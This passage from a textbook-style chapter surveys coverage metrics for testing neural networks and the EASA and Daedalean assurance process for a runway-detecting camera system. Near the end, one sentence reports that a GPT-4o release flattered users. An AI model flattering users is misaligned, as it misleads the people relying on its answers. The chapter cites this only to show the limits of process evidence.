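Tests 1 and 2 already make every condition, and the decision itself, both true and false. But a program that checked only whether $c \neq 4$ would pass both. Test 3 exposes the mistake because it differs from test 2 only in the value of $a > 3$, and the correct decision changes. Tests 3 and 4 isolate $b = 0$ in the same way, and tests 1 and 4 isolate $c \neq 4$.

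We learn very little about a neural network from these measures. A simple network's code runs the same loop for every input, multiplying, adding and replacing negative numbers with zero. In the earlier network that doubles its input, $2\max(0, x) - 2\max(0, -x)$, the single input 1 runs every line. It also takes both branches of the ReLU, because one neuron receives 1 and the other receives −1. If training had set the output weights to 3.29 instead of 2, the code and its coverage would be the same. The parameters determine what the network computes, and code coverage doesn't measure them.

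### Counting active neurons

Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of lines in *DeepXplore* (2017). Their measure, *neuron coverage*, treats a neuron as covered if at least one test pushes its output above a threshold $t$:

$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{\text{neurons with output above } t \text{ in at least one test}}{\text{all neurons}}$$

In the doubling network with $t = 0$, the input 3 activates the first neuron but not the second, so coverage is 50%. Adding the input −1 brings it to 100%.

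The DeepXplore program altered images to simultaneously raise neuron coverage and make several networks trained for the same task disagree. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) points out that this comparison avoids the work of labelling images by hand, since at least one network is wrong when two disagree. DeepXplore's images reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of randomly picked images, and retraining on DeepXplore's images improved accuracy by up to 3%.

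Tests can reach full neuron coverage and still miss a serious error. The network $g$ in the ACAS Xu discussion had five neurons and a spike between the points of its table. At $x = 2$, all five neurons are active and the output is correct, so a single test there passes and gives 100% coverage. But at $x = 0.5$, the network outputs 2.5 instead of 0.5.

Larger networks can be just as easy to cover. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, tested a classifier of handwritten digits with sets of 800 images. A set of only one digit and a set with all ten both reached 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of zero. Almost every test exercises almost every neuron to some degree, whereas a line of code may run only in rare cases.

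Raising the threshold makes full coverage harder to reach, but nobody knows where the threshold should be. When Usman and colleagues ran the standard test images through a ResNet20 network, neuron coverage was 100% at a threshold of 0.2, 99.16% at 0.5 and 13.99% at 0.75.

A positive threshold also makes the score depend on the arbitrary scale of the weights. With $t = 0.5$, the input 0.3 doesn't cover the first neuron of the doubling network, whose output is 0.3. Changing the neuron's incoming weight from 1 to 10 and its outgoing weight from 2 to 0.2 leaves the network's function the same but raises the neuron's output to 3, so it counts as covered.

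### Finer measures

Later measures track more than whether a neuron turned on. *k-multisection coverage* records the lowest and highest output each neuron had on the training data, divides that range into $k$ equal sections, and measures the share of sections that the tests reach. If a neuron's range is 0 to 10 and $k$ is 5, tests that produce outputs of 1, 3 and 9 reach three of the five sections, or 60%.

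For each neuron, *boundary coverage* measures whether any test pushed its output below the lowest value seen in training, and whether any pushed it above the highest. Standard test sets scored only 0.6% to 5.6% on the five networks that Usman and colleagues measured, because ordinary test images resemble the training images. A high score would require inputs unlike the training data, some of which the network may never receive in use.

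Sun and colleagues proposed *sign-sign coverage*, which adapts MC/DC. It treats a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. A neuron's sign is positive if the ReLU leaves its value unchanged and negative if the ReLU replaces it with zero. Two tests cover a pair of neurons in neighbouring layers if both neurons change sign from one test to the other while every other neuron in the earlier layer keeps its sign.

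Their own example reveals a difficulty with this. Two inputs give the following values before the ReLU:

| Input | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Later neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 |

Zero counts as positive, so A is the only neuron in the earlier layer that changes sign, and the two inputs cover the pair of A and the later neuron. This is supposed to show that A affects the later neuron independently. But the later neuron's value is 2 times A's output, minus 7 times B's, plus C's. Switching off A alone would have lowered that value only from 0.8 to 0, which still counts as positive. The drop to −14 came from B, whose output rose from 0 to 2 without changing sign. In ordinary MC/DC a condition is either true or false, so one that hasn't flipped hasn't changed, but a neuron's output can change a lot while its sign stays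 the same.

*Surprise coverage* compares each test with the training data. It measures how unusual the pattern of outputs from all the neurons in one layer is, for example by its distance from the patterns that training examples produced. It then divides the range of surprise values into sections and counts how many the tests reach, so a good score requires a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The tester has to choose the layer and an upper limit on surprise, which is meant to exclude irrelevant inputs, such as a picture of an apple in a test of a traffic-sign classifier.

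Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, accept that earlier neuron measures show little correlation with the quality of a test set. They blame the habit of looking at neurons one at a time, and argue that a measure should describe how a whole layer's outputs are distributed. Their replacement, NLC, which they presented at a software engineering conference in 2023, starts from the *variance* of each neuron's output (its average squared distance from the mean) and the *covariance* of each pair of neurons, which measures how far their outputs rise and fall together. For a layer with $m$ neurons, NLC is the average size of these numbers:

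$$\text{NLC}_{\text{layer}} = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \left|\operatorname{cov}(i,j)\right|$$

When $i$ and $j$ are the same neuron, the covariance is that neuron's variance. The network's score is the sum of its layers' scores. NLC needs no threshold or number of sections, so it avoids the arbitrary choices that the other measures require.

### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

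Measuring coverage is useful only if test sets with higher coverage tend to reveal more faults. Coverage can rise whenever a test set grows, so the rise that early studies found after adding *adversarial inputs* (inputs altered slightly to make a network err) does not by itself show this. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, started with 5,000 ordinary photographs, which gave a k-multisection coverage of 58.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.83%, while adding 5,000 more ordinary ones instead raised it to 64.50%.

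They therefore compared test sets of equal size. For nine combinations of network and dataset, covering images, driving and speech, they built 500 test sets at a time, each with a random mixture of ordinary and adversarial inputs. They then calculated the *Spearman correlation* between coverage and the share of adversarial inputs. This is 1 if both put the test sets in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Here are the results for the six photograph and digit classifiers, using test sets of 1,000 inputs and one common method of making adversarial images:

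| Network, data | Neuron | k-multisection | Boundary | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | −0.10 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | −0.18 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | −0.26 | −0.49 | 0.01 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 0.06 | −0.24 | −0.02 | −0.16 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.03 | −0.14 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | −0.26 | 0.24 | −0.34 | −0.01 |

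Across the 29 combinations of network, data and attack, k-multisection coverage had at least a moderate positive correlation (0.4 or more) in one and a negative correlation in 13. Chen and colleagues suggest that adversarial inputs mostly produce neuron outputs in the same ranges as ordinary inputs, so counting the ranges covered doesn't distinguish the two.

Sign-sign coverage takes so long to compute that they tried it only on VGG-16 with the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Across 200 test sets of 1,000 images each, coverage tended to be lower when more of the images were adversarial (correlation −0.54). A higher score therefore can't be taken as a sign of more adversarial inputs without first checking the particular network. But this result comes from one network and one attack, so it doesn't establish that sign-sign coverage is usually misleading.

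The share of adversarial inputs is also an imperfect stand-in for what testers care about, because people make adversarial images deliberately, while most of a network's errors in use will be on ordinary inputs. When Chen and colleagues used only ordinary inputs and counted the errors they revealed, no coverage measure correlated even moderately with that count on any network. This is partly because accurate networks make few errors, so the test sets hardly differed in how many they revealed. The result is therefore weaker evidence against coverage than it looks, but it doesn't support the claim that coverage works.

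### Counting faults instead of errors

Counting errors can also overstate how many faults a test set finds, because many errors may have the same cause. If a network misreads a hundred blurred fours as nines for one reason, a test set with all hundred images reveals no more faults than a test set with three of them. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, grouped similar errors into clusters and counted each cluster as one fault. For one digit classifier, about 9,300 errors formed 85 clusters.

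To check whether the clusters meant something, they retrained a network on most of the images in one cluster and tested it on the rest of that cluster. It got 67% of these right on average, compared with 28% of the images in other clusters. So errors in the same cluster seem to have related causes, although the boundaries between clusters are not sharp.

They then compared coverage with *geometric diversity*, which ignores the network under test. A separate, already trained network turns each image into a list of numbers that describe its features, and the diversity of a test set is

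$$G = \det(VV^{T})$$

where each row of $V$ describes one image. The determinant measures the squared volume that the rows span. With two images and two features, the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) give 1. The more similar rows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) give 0.36, and two identical rows give 0.

The researchers drew 60 random test sets at each of several sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and correlated the sets' diversity and neuron coverage with the number of faults they found. On two digit classifiers, a clothing classifier and a CIFAR-10 network, the correlations for geometric diversity were between 0.25 and 0.39. The correlations for neuron coverage ranged from −0.22 to 0.29, and most were not statistically significant.

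Geometric diversity was the more consistent measure, and it can be computed before running the network. But Aghababaeyan and colleagues overstate its advantage when they say it far outperforms coverage at revealing faults. All of those diversity correlations are weak by the scale Chen and colleagues use. A correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the rankings.

### What happens when testers aim for coverage

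Even if neuron coverage predicts little about an existing test set, it could still help a program search for new tests. Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues examined this in 2020 by adding a term that favoured higher neuron coverage to PGD, an attack that repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels in the direction that increases the network's loss. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) reports that the extra term made the attack worse at producing adversarial images. Harel-Canada and colleagues also found that pursuing coverage can produce less natural images.

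Using four datasets and nine models, Yang and colleagues divided generated images into those that raised coverage and those that left it unchanged, then retrained networks on each group. The networks trained on the coverage-raising images were not significantly better than the others. Methods that followed the gradient also found more errors than methods guided by coverage.

Coverage-guided testing can still be useful. The coverage-guided programs, which could also rotate and blur images, found failures that training on gradient-based attacks did not repair. Even when Yang and colleagues limited the programs to the small pixel changes that gradient methods use, that training did not repair the failures they found. A tester who used only the stronger gradient-based attack would have missed a different kind of weakness. But Yang and colleagues found no reason to think that the rising coverage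 score made the tests valuable.

### Evidence in favour

Sun and colleagues defend their coverage measures by pointing to the errors the measures helped to find. They trained ten small digit classifiers, each at least 97% accurate, and generated pairs of similar images to meet the requirements of sign-sign coverage. The image pairs covered between 87% and 100% of the neuron pairs, and the network gave the two images different labels in 6% to 19% of the image pairs. Those are many errors for classifiers this accurate. However, the program looked for the smallest change to an image that would flip the chosen neurons, and a search for small changes with large internal effects might find such errors even if nobody measured coverage.

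Usman and colleagues found that some measures respond to inputs designed to make a network fail, as they should. When they replaced up to 10% of a digit test set with adversarial images, 10 of the 14 measures and settings they tried gave higher scores. Five rose with images containing a hidden trigger that made the network answer "7". Neuron coverage at a threshold of zero did not rise in either experiment.

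Accuracy fell from about 98% to 89% in both experiments, so a tester with labels would have noticed anyway. Coverage was more useful for comparing test sets with different numbers of digits. Accuracy was nearly the same on a set with one digit as on a set with all ten, but 11 of the 14 coverage measures were highest on the set with all ten. Coverage can therefore reveal that a test set is narrow when its error rate looks fine. Here a tester could also have counted the digits, but images differ in many ways that have no label to count.

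Surprise coverage has the best record of the measures that use a network's internal outputs. In the study by Chen and colleagues, its likelihood-based version had moderate to very strong correlations for five of the nine combinations, with values up to 0.99 for driving networks. These correlations depended on the upper limit for surprise, which Chen and colleagues had set at the largest value among the test inputs. When they lowered the limit enough to exclude the most surprising 10%, the correlation for the digit classifier in the table fell from 0.91 to −0.21. Some drop is expected, since adversarial inputs are often the surprising ones, but nobody has a rule for choosing the limit in advance.

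Another approach measures coverage of the inputs instead of the neurons. Swaroopa Dola, Matthew Dwyer and Mary Lou Soffa (2023) used a *variational autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress images into a short list of features and rebuild them from that list. A feature might correspond to the slant or thickness of a handwritten digit. Their measure counts how many combinations of feature values the tests include. With three features, each divided into four ranges, there are three pairs of features with 16 combinations each, or 48 in total. Each image covers one combination per pair, so covering all 48 takes at least 16 images.

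*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) describes this measure's correlation with fault detection as strong. It makes sense that it would work better than neuron coverage, because people can recognise what an untested combination of slant and thickness means more easily than an untested range of neuron 4,017. But the autoencoder learns its features from data. If the data contain no photographs taken at night, the list of combinations may leave them out, and a test set could cover the whole list without including any. Engineers can reduce this risk by writing down the operating conditions themselves, as they did for an airborne camera system.

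### The dispute over NLC

Kim and colleagues presented their criticism of NLC at the same conference series in 2026. Their main objection is that adding tests can lower the score. Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10. The mean is 0 and the variance is

$$\frac{10^2 + (-10)^2}{2} = 100$$

Two more tests give outputs of +5 and −5. The mean is still 0, but the variance is now

$$\frac{100 + 100 + 25 + 25}{4} = 62.5$$

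The larger test set includes everything in the smaller one and may well reveal more faults, yet its score is 37.5% lower.

Yuan and colleagues had noticed the problem and made their program ignore any tests that would lower the score. The score therefore depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the program ignores +5 and −5 and reports 100. If +5 and −5 come first, the score starts at 25 and rises to 62.5 when the program adds +10 and −10.

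Kim and colleagues checked how much this matters by shuffling standard test sets 20 times. On CIFAR-10, the lowest NLC for the same images was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest, depending on the network. On ImageNet, a much larger and more varied set of photographs, it was 7.46% to 10.42% below. A developer whose new test set scored 8% higher than the old one couldn't tell whether the new set was better or the order of its images had raised the score.

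NLC also has no maximum, so you can't tell from a score of 40 how much testing remains. Layers contribute to it unevenly, with the last layer supplying more than 89% of the total in every network examined. Both problems are related to scale. NLC has no threshold to choose, but the same rescaling by 10 that changed neuron coverage makes a neuron's variance 100 times larger.

The two groups also disagree about how to judge a measure. Yuan and colleagues ranked several test sets by how good they thought each was, then checked whether each measure produced the same order. For example, they placed an ordinary test set above a set of images with slight perturbations that didn't change the network's answers. Only NLC matched that ranking.

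Kim and colleagues tested the assumption with 101 *mutants*, versions of a network with deliberately added faults like those developers make. The ordinary images exposed 44 mutants and the perturbed images 46. The difference is too small to show that the perturbed images were better, but the result undermines the assumption that they were clearly worse. Without that assumption, NLC's agreement with the ranking is not evidence that NLC measures test quality.

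They suggest replacing the sum of covariances with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which, like geometric diversity, measures a volume. The determinant would distinguish patterns of correlation that NLC treats as equal. They acknowledge that this wouldn't fix the basic faults, because the score could still fall when tests are added and would still have no maximum. They accept that NLC can be useful for guiding a program that generates tests, and say that part of the original study was properly designed.

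### When to stop testing

A developer who wants to stop testing at a certain coverage score needs a measure with certain mathematical properties. Kim and colleagues ask that adding a test never lower the score, that the order of the tests make no difference, and that the score have a known upper limit. NLC fails all three in one form or another. Neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage satisfy them, because each counts items from a fixed list and an item that one test has covered stays covered. Surprise coverage satisfies them only if the tester sets its range beforehand. If the range comes from the tests, one very unusual input can widen it and lower the score.

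These properties are not enough, since counting tests up to a fixed quota of 1,000 would satisfy them too. The score must also indicate something about the faults that remain. At a minimum, of two test sets with the same number of realistic inputs, the one with the higher score should usually find more distinct faults, even in networks the measure's designers didn't use to develop it. The developer also needs to know how many serious faults are likely to remain at a given score. If 90% coverage leaves one serious fault undiscovered in some networks and fifty in others, stopping at 90% is arbitrary.

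No current measure meets this standard. Neuron coverage is too easy to complete, and k-multisection coverage correlates too poorly with the faults found. Surprise coverage depends too much on its settings. Coverage of a learned input space is the most promising, but a developer can't tell from a strong correlation which score is high enough.

Ordinary code coverage would not fully meet it either. Chen and colleagues cite a study of Java programs in which, after controlling for the number of tests, coverage had only a low to moderate correlation with the faults found. Engineers still find code coverage useful because they can read an unexecuted line and write a test for it. A neuron that no test activates is harder to interpret because, as Usman and colleagues note, the tests may have missed something or the network may not need that neuron. An inactive neuron is worth investigating, but activating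 every neuron is a poor reason to stop testing.

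## An airborne camera system: data and process evidence where no exact specification exists

Developers of a camera system for aircraft have no exact specification to check it against and no neuron count that shows when they have tested enough. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes two joint projects in which Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software, and EASA, the European aviation regulator, looked for other evidence. The first, from July 2019 to March 2020, examined a system that guides small aircraft to a runway. The second, from July 2020 to May 2021, examined one that detects other aircraft. The projects produced a development process with requirements for the data and the training as well as for the finished network.

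### Finding a runway in an image

EASA uses the landing system as a worked example in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. A camera on the aircraft's nose captures images of paved runways in daylight and good visibility. A neural network takes a 512-by-512-pixel image and estimates the positions of the runway's four corners. Ordinary software calculates the aircraft's position from the corners, smooths the result over successive images, and shows the pilot, who still flies the aircraft, how far it is from the correct descent path.

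Small errors in the corners matter more when the aircraft is far from the runway. If the runway appears 20 pixels wide and the network's corners make it 21, the aircraft seems about 5% closer than it is, because apparent width is inversely proportional to distance. Near the runway, where the width might be 200 pixels, a one-pixel error changes the estimated distance by only 0.5%.

Each image contains 786,432 colour values with 256 possible levels each, so the number of possible images is about 1.9 million digits long. Most of these images are noise that no camera would record, but nobody has a formula that identifies the ones showing a runway and locates its corners. A person can mark the corners in any one picture, which is enough to check individual answers but not to write a complete specification.

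### The W-shaped process

Aviation engineers traditionally draw development as a V. The left arm runs down from the requirements for the aircraft to the design of each part, and the right arm runs up through tests of the parts and then of the whole. For a learned component, EASA and Daedalean turned the V into a W. The first half ends with tests of the trained network, and the second with tests of the version that runs on the aircraft.

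| Step | Evidence it should leave |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Reviewed requirements for safety and performance, the operating conditions with their ranges, and quality criteria for the data |
| Data management | Checked labels, a record of each image's origin and changes, and separate training, validation and test sets |
| Learning process management | The planned network design, loss, learning rule and settings, the expected performance, and a bound on errors with new inputs |
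| Training | Loss curves, results on the validation set, and evidence that repeating the training gives a similar network |
| Learning process verification | Results on the test set, and tests of stability and robustness |
| Implementation | A list of every change that fits the network to the aircraft's computer, and the effect of each |
| Verification of the deployed network | The same kinds of tests on the aircraft's hardware, then with its real sensors |
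| Independent check of data and learning | Confirmation that the earlier checks were complete |

(Engineers use the *validation set* to compare candidate networks during development, so that the test set stays untouched. This is unrelated to validation in the sense of checking that a specification captures what people need.) After these steps, engineers verify the requirements for the complete system by conventional methods.

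The operating conditions for the landing system include altitude, distance to the runway, sideways deviation, angle of descent, time of day and weather. Engineers add conditions that affect the camera, such as brightness and contrast. Experts then check whether the list is complete and its ranges make sense.

EASA wants the training plan to cover details such as how the program sets the initial parameters. The network must also not keep learning in flight, because the engineers would not have tested the changed network.

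Loss curves alone are weak evidence, since BLOOM's looked healthy while its layers drifted apart. Daedalean relied as little as possible on the training software being correct and planned to run most of its checks on the network in the form that would fly. Those checks could reveal a training fault that made the outputs worse, whatever its cause, if the tests included a situation where the fault mattered.

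EASA separates several properties that people might lump together as "works reliably":

- *Performance* is how well the network does on the test set and against each requirement.
- *Stability of the learning algorithm* means that small changes to the training data, or a different random start, don't produce a very different network.
- *Stability of the trained network* means that small disturbances of the input, such as sensor noise, don't change the output much.
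- *Robustness* is how the network copes with adverse conditions, such as snow and fog, with inputs from outside its operating conditions, and with inputs designed to make it fail.

Daedalean trained the network several times on different subsets of the data and compared the results to check whether learning was stable. Mathematical proofs could help with robustness, but EASA notes that they currently cover only small changes to individual inputs, like the slightly altered pictures in the verification competition.

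The network deployed on the aircraft gets its own tests because it may compute a different function from the trained network, as happened on Anthropic's servers. To deploy the network, engineers may have to convert it to another format or use numbers with fewer digits. EASA asks them to decide in advance how much the outputs may differ, run the deployed network on the test set, and explain any difference in the results.

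The landing system never completed this part. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues report on its March 2021 flight tests in Florida in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (2021). Because time was short, the system flew on uncertified graphics processors rather than the hardware a finished product would use.

The tests consisted of 18 approaches over two flights. Balduzzi and colleagues, who worked on the project for Daedalean, concluded that the system had performed well and that they understood its failures. Even 18 flawless approaches would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 15%, and approaches on the same flight share weather and a camera. The flights were useful for finding practical problems, but the case for the system's reliability has to rest mostly on the recorded images.

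### Judging the data

The evidence starts with the labels, because every later number depends on them. For the landing system, people marked the four corners in every image. Several people worked independently to label the images and check the labels, and reviewers inspected samples under ISO 2859-1, a standard for deciding from a sample whether to accept a whole batch.

Independent labellers catch each other's individual mistakes, but not a mistake they all make. For example, on some runways aircraft must land beyond a marked line some distance past the start of the pavement. If the instructions tell every labeller to mark the start of the pavement, the labels will all agree and the system will guide aircraft to the wrong spot.

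The flight tests could expose such a mistake because they compared the system's output with the GPS position. GPS serves here as the second instrument did in the faulty-sensor example. EASA's example proposes continuing the comparison in service, using GPS and the radio guidance available at some airports, and recording cases where either differs from the camera system's output.

*Completeness* means that the data include all the situations in the operating conditions. One way to check is to divide each condition into ranges, which splits the space of conditions into boxes, and count the images in each box. Another is to project the data onto two or three dimensions and look for empty regions. EASA expects such checks to need expert judgement in most cases.

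*Representativeness* means that situations appear in the data in the right proportions. For simple quantities such as altitude or brightness, standard statistical tests can compare the data with the expected distribution.

The two aims can conflict. Suppose that 2% of approaches are into a low sun. A representative test set of 5,000 independent images would contain about 100 of these, which is enough to measure the error rate in low sun only to within about 14 percentage points. With 2,500 low-sun images, the margin shrinks to 2.7 points, but the test set is no longer representative. If the network errs on 10% of the low-sun images and 1% of the others, the plain average is 5.5%. Weighting the two rates by how often the conditions occur gives the right figure:

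$$0.02 \times 10\% + 0.98 \times 1\% \approx 1.2\%$$

This works only if somebody knows the 2% figure, and reliable information about how often things happen in operation is hard to get. According to slides from a later EASA research project on approving machine learning, completeness and representativeness often go unaddressed and few tools exist for checking them.

Images also vary in ways that no list of conditions captures, such as the scenery around the runway. In one picture in the report by Balduzzi and colleagues, trees hide the runway's corners, which is not a matter of altitude, weather or time of day. For such variation, developers can use a *discriminator*, a program that estimates how likely data are to come from the same distribution as the training data. It can also run in flight, where the landing system switches off its guidance if the discriminator's estimate is too low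 or the network's own estimate of its uncertainty is too high.

The last criterion is *independence* of the test set. At a minimum, no image may be in both the training data and the test data, but that is not enough here. Two frames from the same approach are nearly identical, and two approaches to the same runway show the same markings and surroundings, so a network could do well by memorising that runway. Daedalean therefore took runways and landings into account when dividing the data, so that the test set included runways the network had not trained on.

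A separate group created the test set, and the developers had no access to it. Nobody labelled its images until the test phase, so the network could not have been tuned to them. If the network fails the test and the developers improve it in response, the test set may no longer count as independent, and they may have to collect a new one.

### Covering pairs of conditions

Before declaring the tests complete, EASA wants developers to confirm that they have evaluated performance for all pairs of operating conditions. Take five conditions, for example time of day, weather, altitude, distance and sideways deviation, and divide each into four ranges. The number of complete combinations is

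$$4^5 = 1{,}024$$

The five conditions form ten pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, so pair coverage requires only

$$\binom{5}{2} \times 4^2 = 10 \times 16 = 160$$

Each test covers ten of the 160 pairs, so covering them all takes at least 16 tests, and a well-chosen set of 16 is enough. That set leaves 1,008 of the 1,024 combinations (98%) untested.

Pair testing is efficient when most faults involve only one or two conditions, but nobody can assume that of a neural network without evidence. If the network always fails in rain at dusk, one of the 16 tests will reveal it. But the failure might also require a third condition, such as a long distance. The 16 tests include only 160 of the 640 combinations of three values, so they have a 75% chance of missing a three-condition failure if every combination is equally likely to cause it.

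One test per combination is also weak evidence if the network fails there only some of the time. Testing 300 independent images in each of the 16 combinations, or 4,800 in total, without an error would support a failure rate below 1% in those combinations. Doing the same for all 1,024 combinations would take 307,200 images. If all the images from one approach count as a single test, the two totals become 4,800 and 307,200 approaches, compared with 18 in the Florida trial.

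Unlike an inactive neuron, a gap in pair coverage shows an engineer what to test next, such as an approach in haze with a large sideways deviation. But the score depends on which conditions and ranges people chose, so tests can cover all 160 pairs without including a tree in front of a runway.

### Bounding errors from the training data

EASA also asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds". The *generalisation gap* is the difference between a model's error on its training data and its expected error on new data from the same distribution. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on this gap, with a stated probability of being wrong.

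The classical approach calculates the bound from the amount of training data and the complexity of the model. A common measure of complexity is the *VC dimension*, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced in 1971. It is the largest number of examples for which some setting of the parameters can produce every possible assignment of yes-or-no labels. A straight line in a plane can separate three suitably placed points in all eight ways but can't do this for any set of four, so its VC dimension is 3. In the version that EASA gives, for VC dimension $d$, $n$ training examples and a probability $\delta$ of being wrong,

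$$\text{gap} < \sqrt{\frac{d \ln(2n/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

For the straight line with 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the gap is below 5.4 percentage points. For a network with a VC dimension of one million, which is modest for image recognition, the bound is 55 points with ten million examples. A network with no training errors could still be wrong about half the time. Reducing the bound to one point would take about 124 billion labelled images.

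The bound is so loose because it has to hold for every parameter setting the network could have, including settings that merely memorise the training data. This generality is useful because the bound still holds after a developer has tried many settings and kept the best, whereas a test set loses its value if the developer uses it to choose. But a fresh test set of about 18,400 independent examples gives a margin of one percentage point, however complex the network is. For now, EASA accepts bounds from testing, which require a large test set. Daedalean planned to combine both kinds of bound.

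Another family of bounds depends on the stability of learning. In the example of fitting $y = wx$ to three points, changing one label from 6 to 12 moved $w$ from 2 to 3.29. If the training set had contained a thousand copies of each point, the same change to a single label would have moved $w$ by only 0.0013. A model that barely depends on any single training example can't be memorising them one by one, so its error on new examples should be close to its training error.

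Turning this into a guarantee for a neural network is difficult. The classical theory makes assumptions about the loss and the learning rule that networks often don't satisfy, and estimating the stability numerically makes the guarantee unreliable. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) calculates limits on the stability instead. The method resembles the interval arithmetic for ACAS Xu, but the intervals contain the network's parameters. A program follows the whole training run and calculates intervals that contain every set of parameters that could result from replacing up to $k$ training examples. It then calculates how much the loss on a new example could vary within those intervals.

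This shows how stable learning is near the training set that the developers happen to have. A second step extends the result to other training sets from the same distribution:

$$\text{expected gap} \le B \times \exp\left(\beta\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}} + \frac{n\beta^2}{8}\right)$$

$B$ is the largest of the calculated limits after each is multiplied by $e^{-\beta k}$, which gives less weight to training sets further from the real one. A larger $\beta$ makes this weight fall faster. With the researchers' default of $\beta = 1/\sqrt{n}$ and 95% confidence, the exponential factor is about 3.9 for any number of examples.

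In experiments on simple two-dimensional data, images and text, the bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than earlier bounds with a valid guarantee. The researchers applied the method to large language models, but trained only a small classifier on the models' output. The enclosures grow as a network gets deeper or trains for longer, and can become too wide to be useful. A deep network that learns to find runways from raw images would be a much harder case.

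The result also concerns the *average* gap over all the training sets the developers might have collected. A regulator has to decide about one network, which may be worse than average. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker sketch a bound for the individual network, but it is looser. For now, their work makes this kind of evidence more plausible for small networks, but it doesn't replace a good test set. Neither bound accounts for wrong labels or for conditions missing from the distribution.

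### A standard that is still a draft

EASA's 2024 guidance is not binding. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have been working since 2019 on a standard for machine learning, known as both ARP6983 and ED-324. Their August 2025 presentation to the US regulator, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. A first ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments, and the committee planned a second ballot for March 2026.

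The committee missed the June target. The working group's web page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, lists the standard as a draft with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked examples should follow by the end of June 2027.

The 2025 draft covers only supervised learning, with parameters that stay fixed after training. Aviation assigns assurance levels from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those whose failure has no effect on safety, and the draft does not cover levels A and B. In EASA's example, a failure of the landing system can contribute to a "hazardous" condition, which normally calls for level B. The draft would then not apply to the landing network unless the designers could justify a lower level, for example by adding an independent safeguard.

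EASA has begun to turn its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, according to its paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific (EASA, 2026). In June 2026 it published a proposed third version of its guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. It took comments on the proposal until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

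From September 2020 to September 2021, the US regulator, the FAA, studied the landing system with Daedalean, partly to find out whether it could use the W-shaped process in its own certification work. The resulting report, by Balduzzi and colleagues, states that it is not FAA policy. When existing rules don't fit a new technology, the FAA can agree with each applicant on the requirements and evidence for that project.

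Working case by case lets the evidence fit the system. A runway detector and a program that predicts engine wear need different tests, and a general list of requirements written too early may include some that nobody can meet, such as useful complexity bounds for large networks. But applicants can't easily tell in advance what the regulator will accept, and two similar systems may have to meet different requirements. EASA also expects to apply its guidance through individual projects until formal rules exist, which narrows the contrast with Europe.

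### What process evidence is worth

A sceptic can object that none of this paperwork shows what the network does. A team could document its data, follow its training plan at every step, and still produce a network that mistakes a motorway for a runway. OpenAI, for example, had a detailed release process when it launched a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. A careless team might get a good network by luck.

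The W-shaped process includes a lot of direct evidence about behaviour, such as the results on the test set and the tests in fog. The objection applies only to the records of where the data came from, who labelled them and how the team divided them. These records affect what a test result means. If most of the test images show runways that also appear in the training data, a low error rate is weak evidence about new runways, and a reviewer could discover the overlap only from the record of how the team divided the data.

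Process evidence may also reduce failures that are too rare for tests to measure. For large airliners, regulators generally want a hazardous failure to happen less than once in ten million flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through operation alone would take about 30 million flight hours without such a failure. Aviation has long handled the same problem in ordinary software by requiring a disciplined process instead of a measured failure rate.

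That precedent is weaker for neural networks. Reviewers of ordinary flight software can trace each piece of code to a requirement, but SAE International and EUROCAE acknowledge that nobody can do this directly for a machine-learned design. The process can keep out mislabelled images and contaminated test sets, but it doesn't let anyone inspect the parameters for a wrong rule. Nobody has a good measurement of how many failures the process prevents, either. That would require comparing the service records of networks developed with and without it, and aviation probably has too few learned systems in safety-related use to do so.

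It makes sense to give the most weight to process evidence that would change how a reviewer interprets a test result. A record that the developers never had access to the test set rules out one way the error rate could be misleading. A document explaining their choice of loss function may help a reviewer ask better questions, but the network could be equally unsafe with or without it.

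## The Epic sepsis alarm: labels, leaked clues and hospitals the model had not seen

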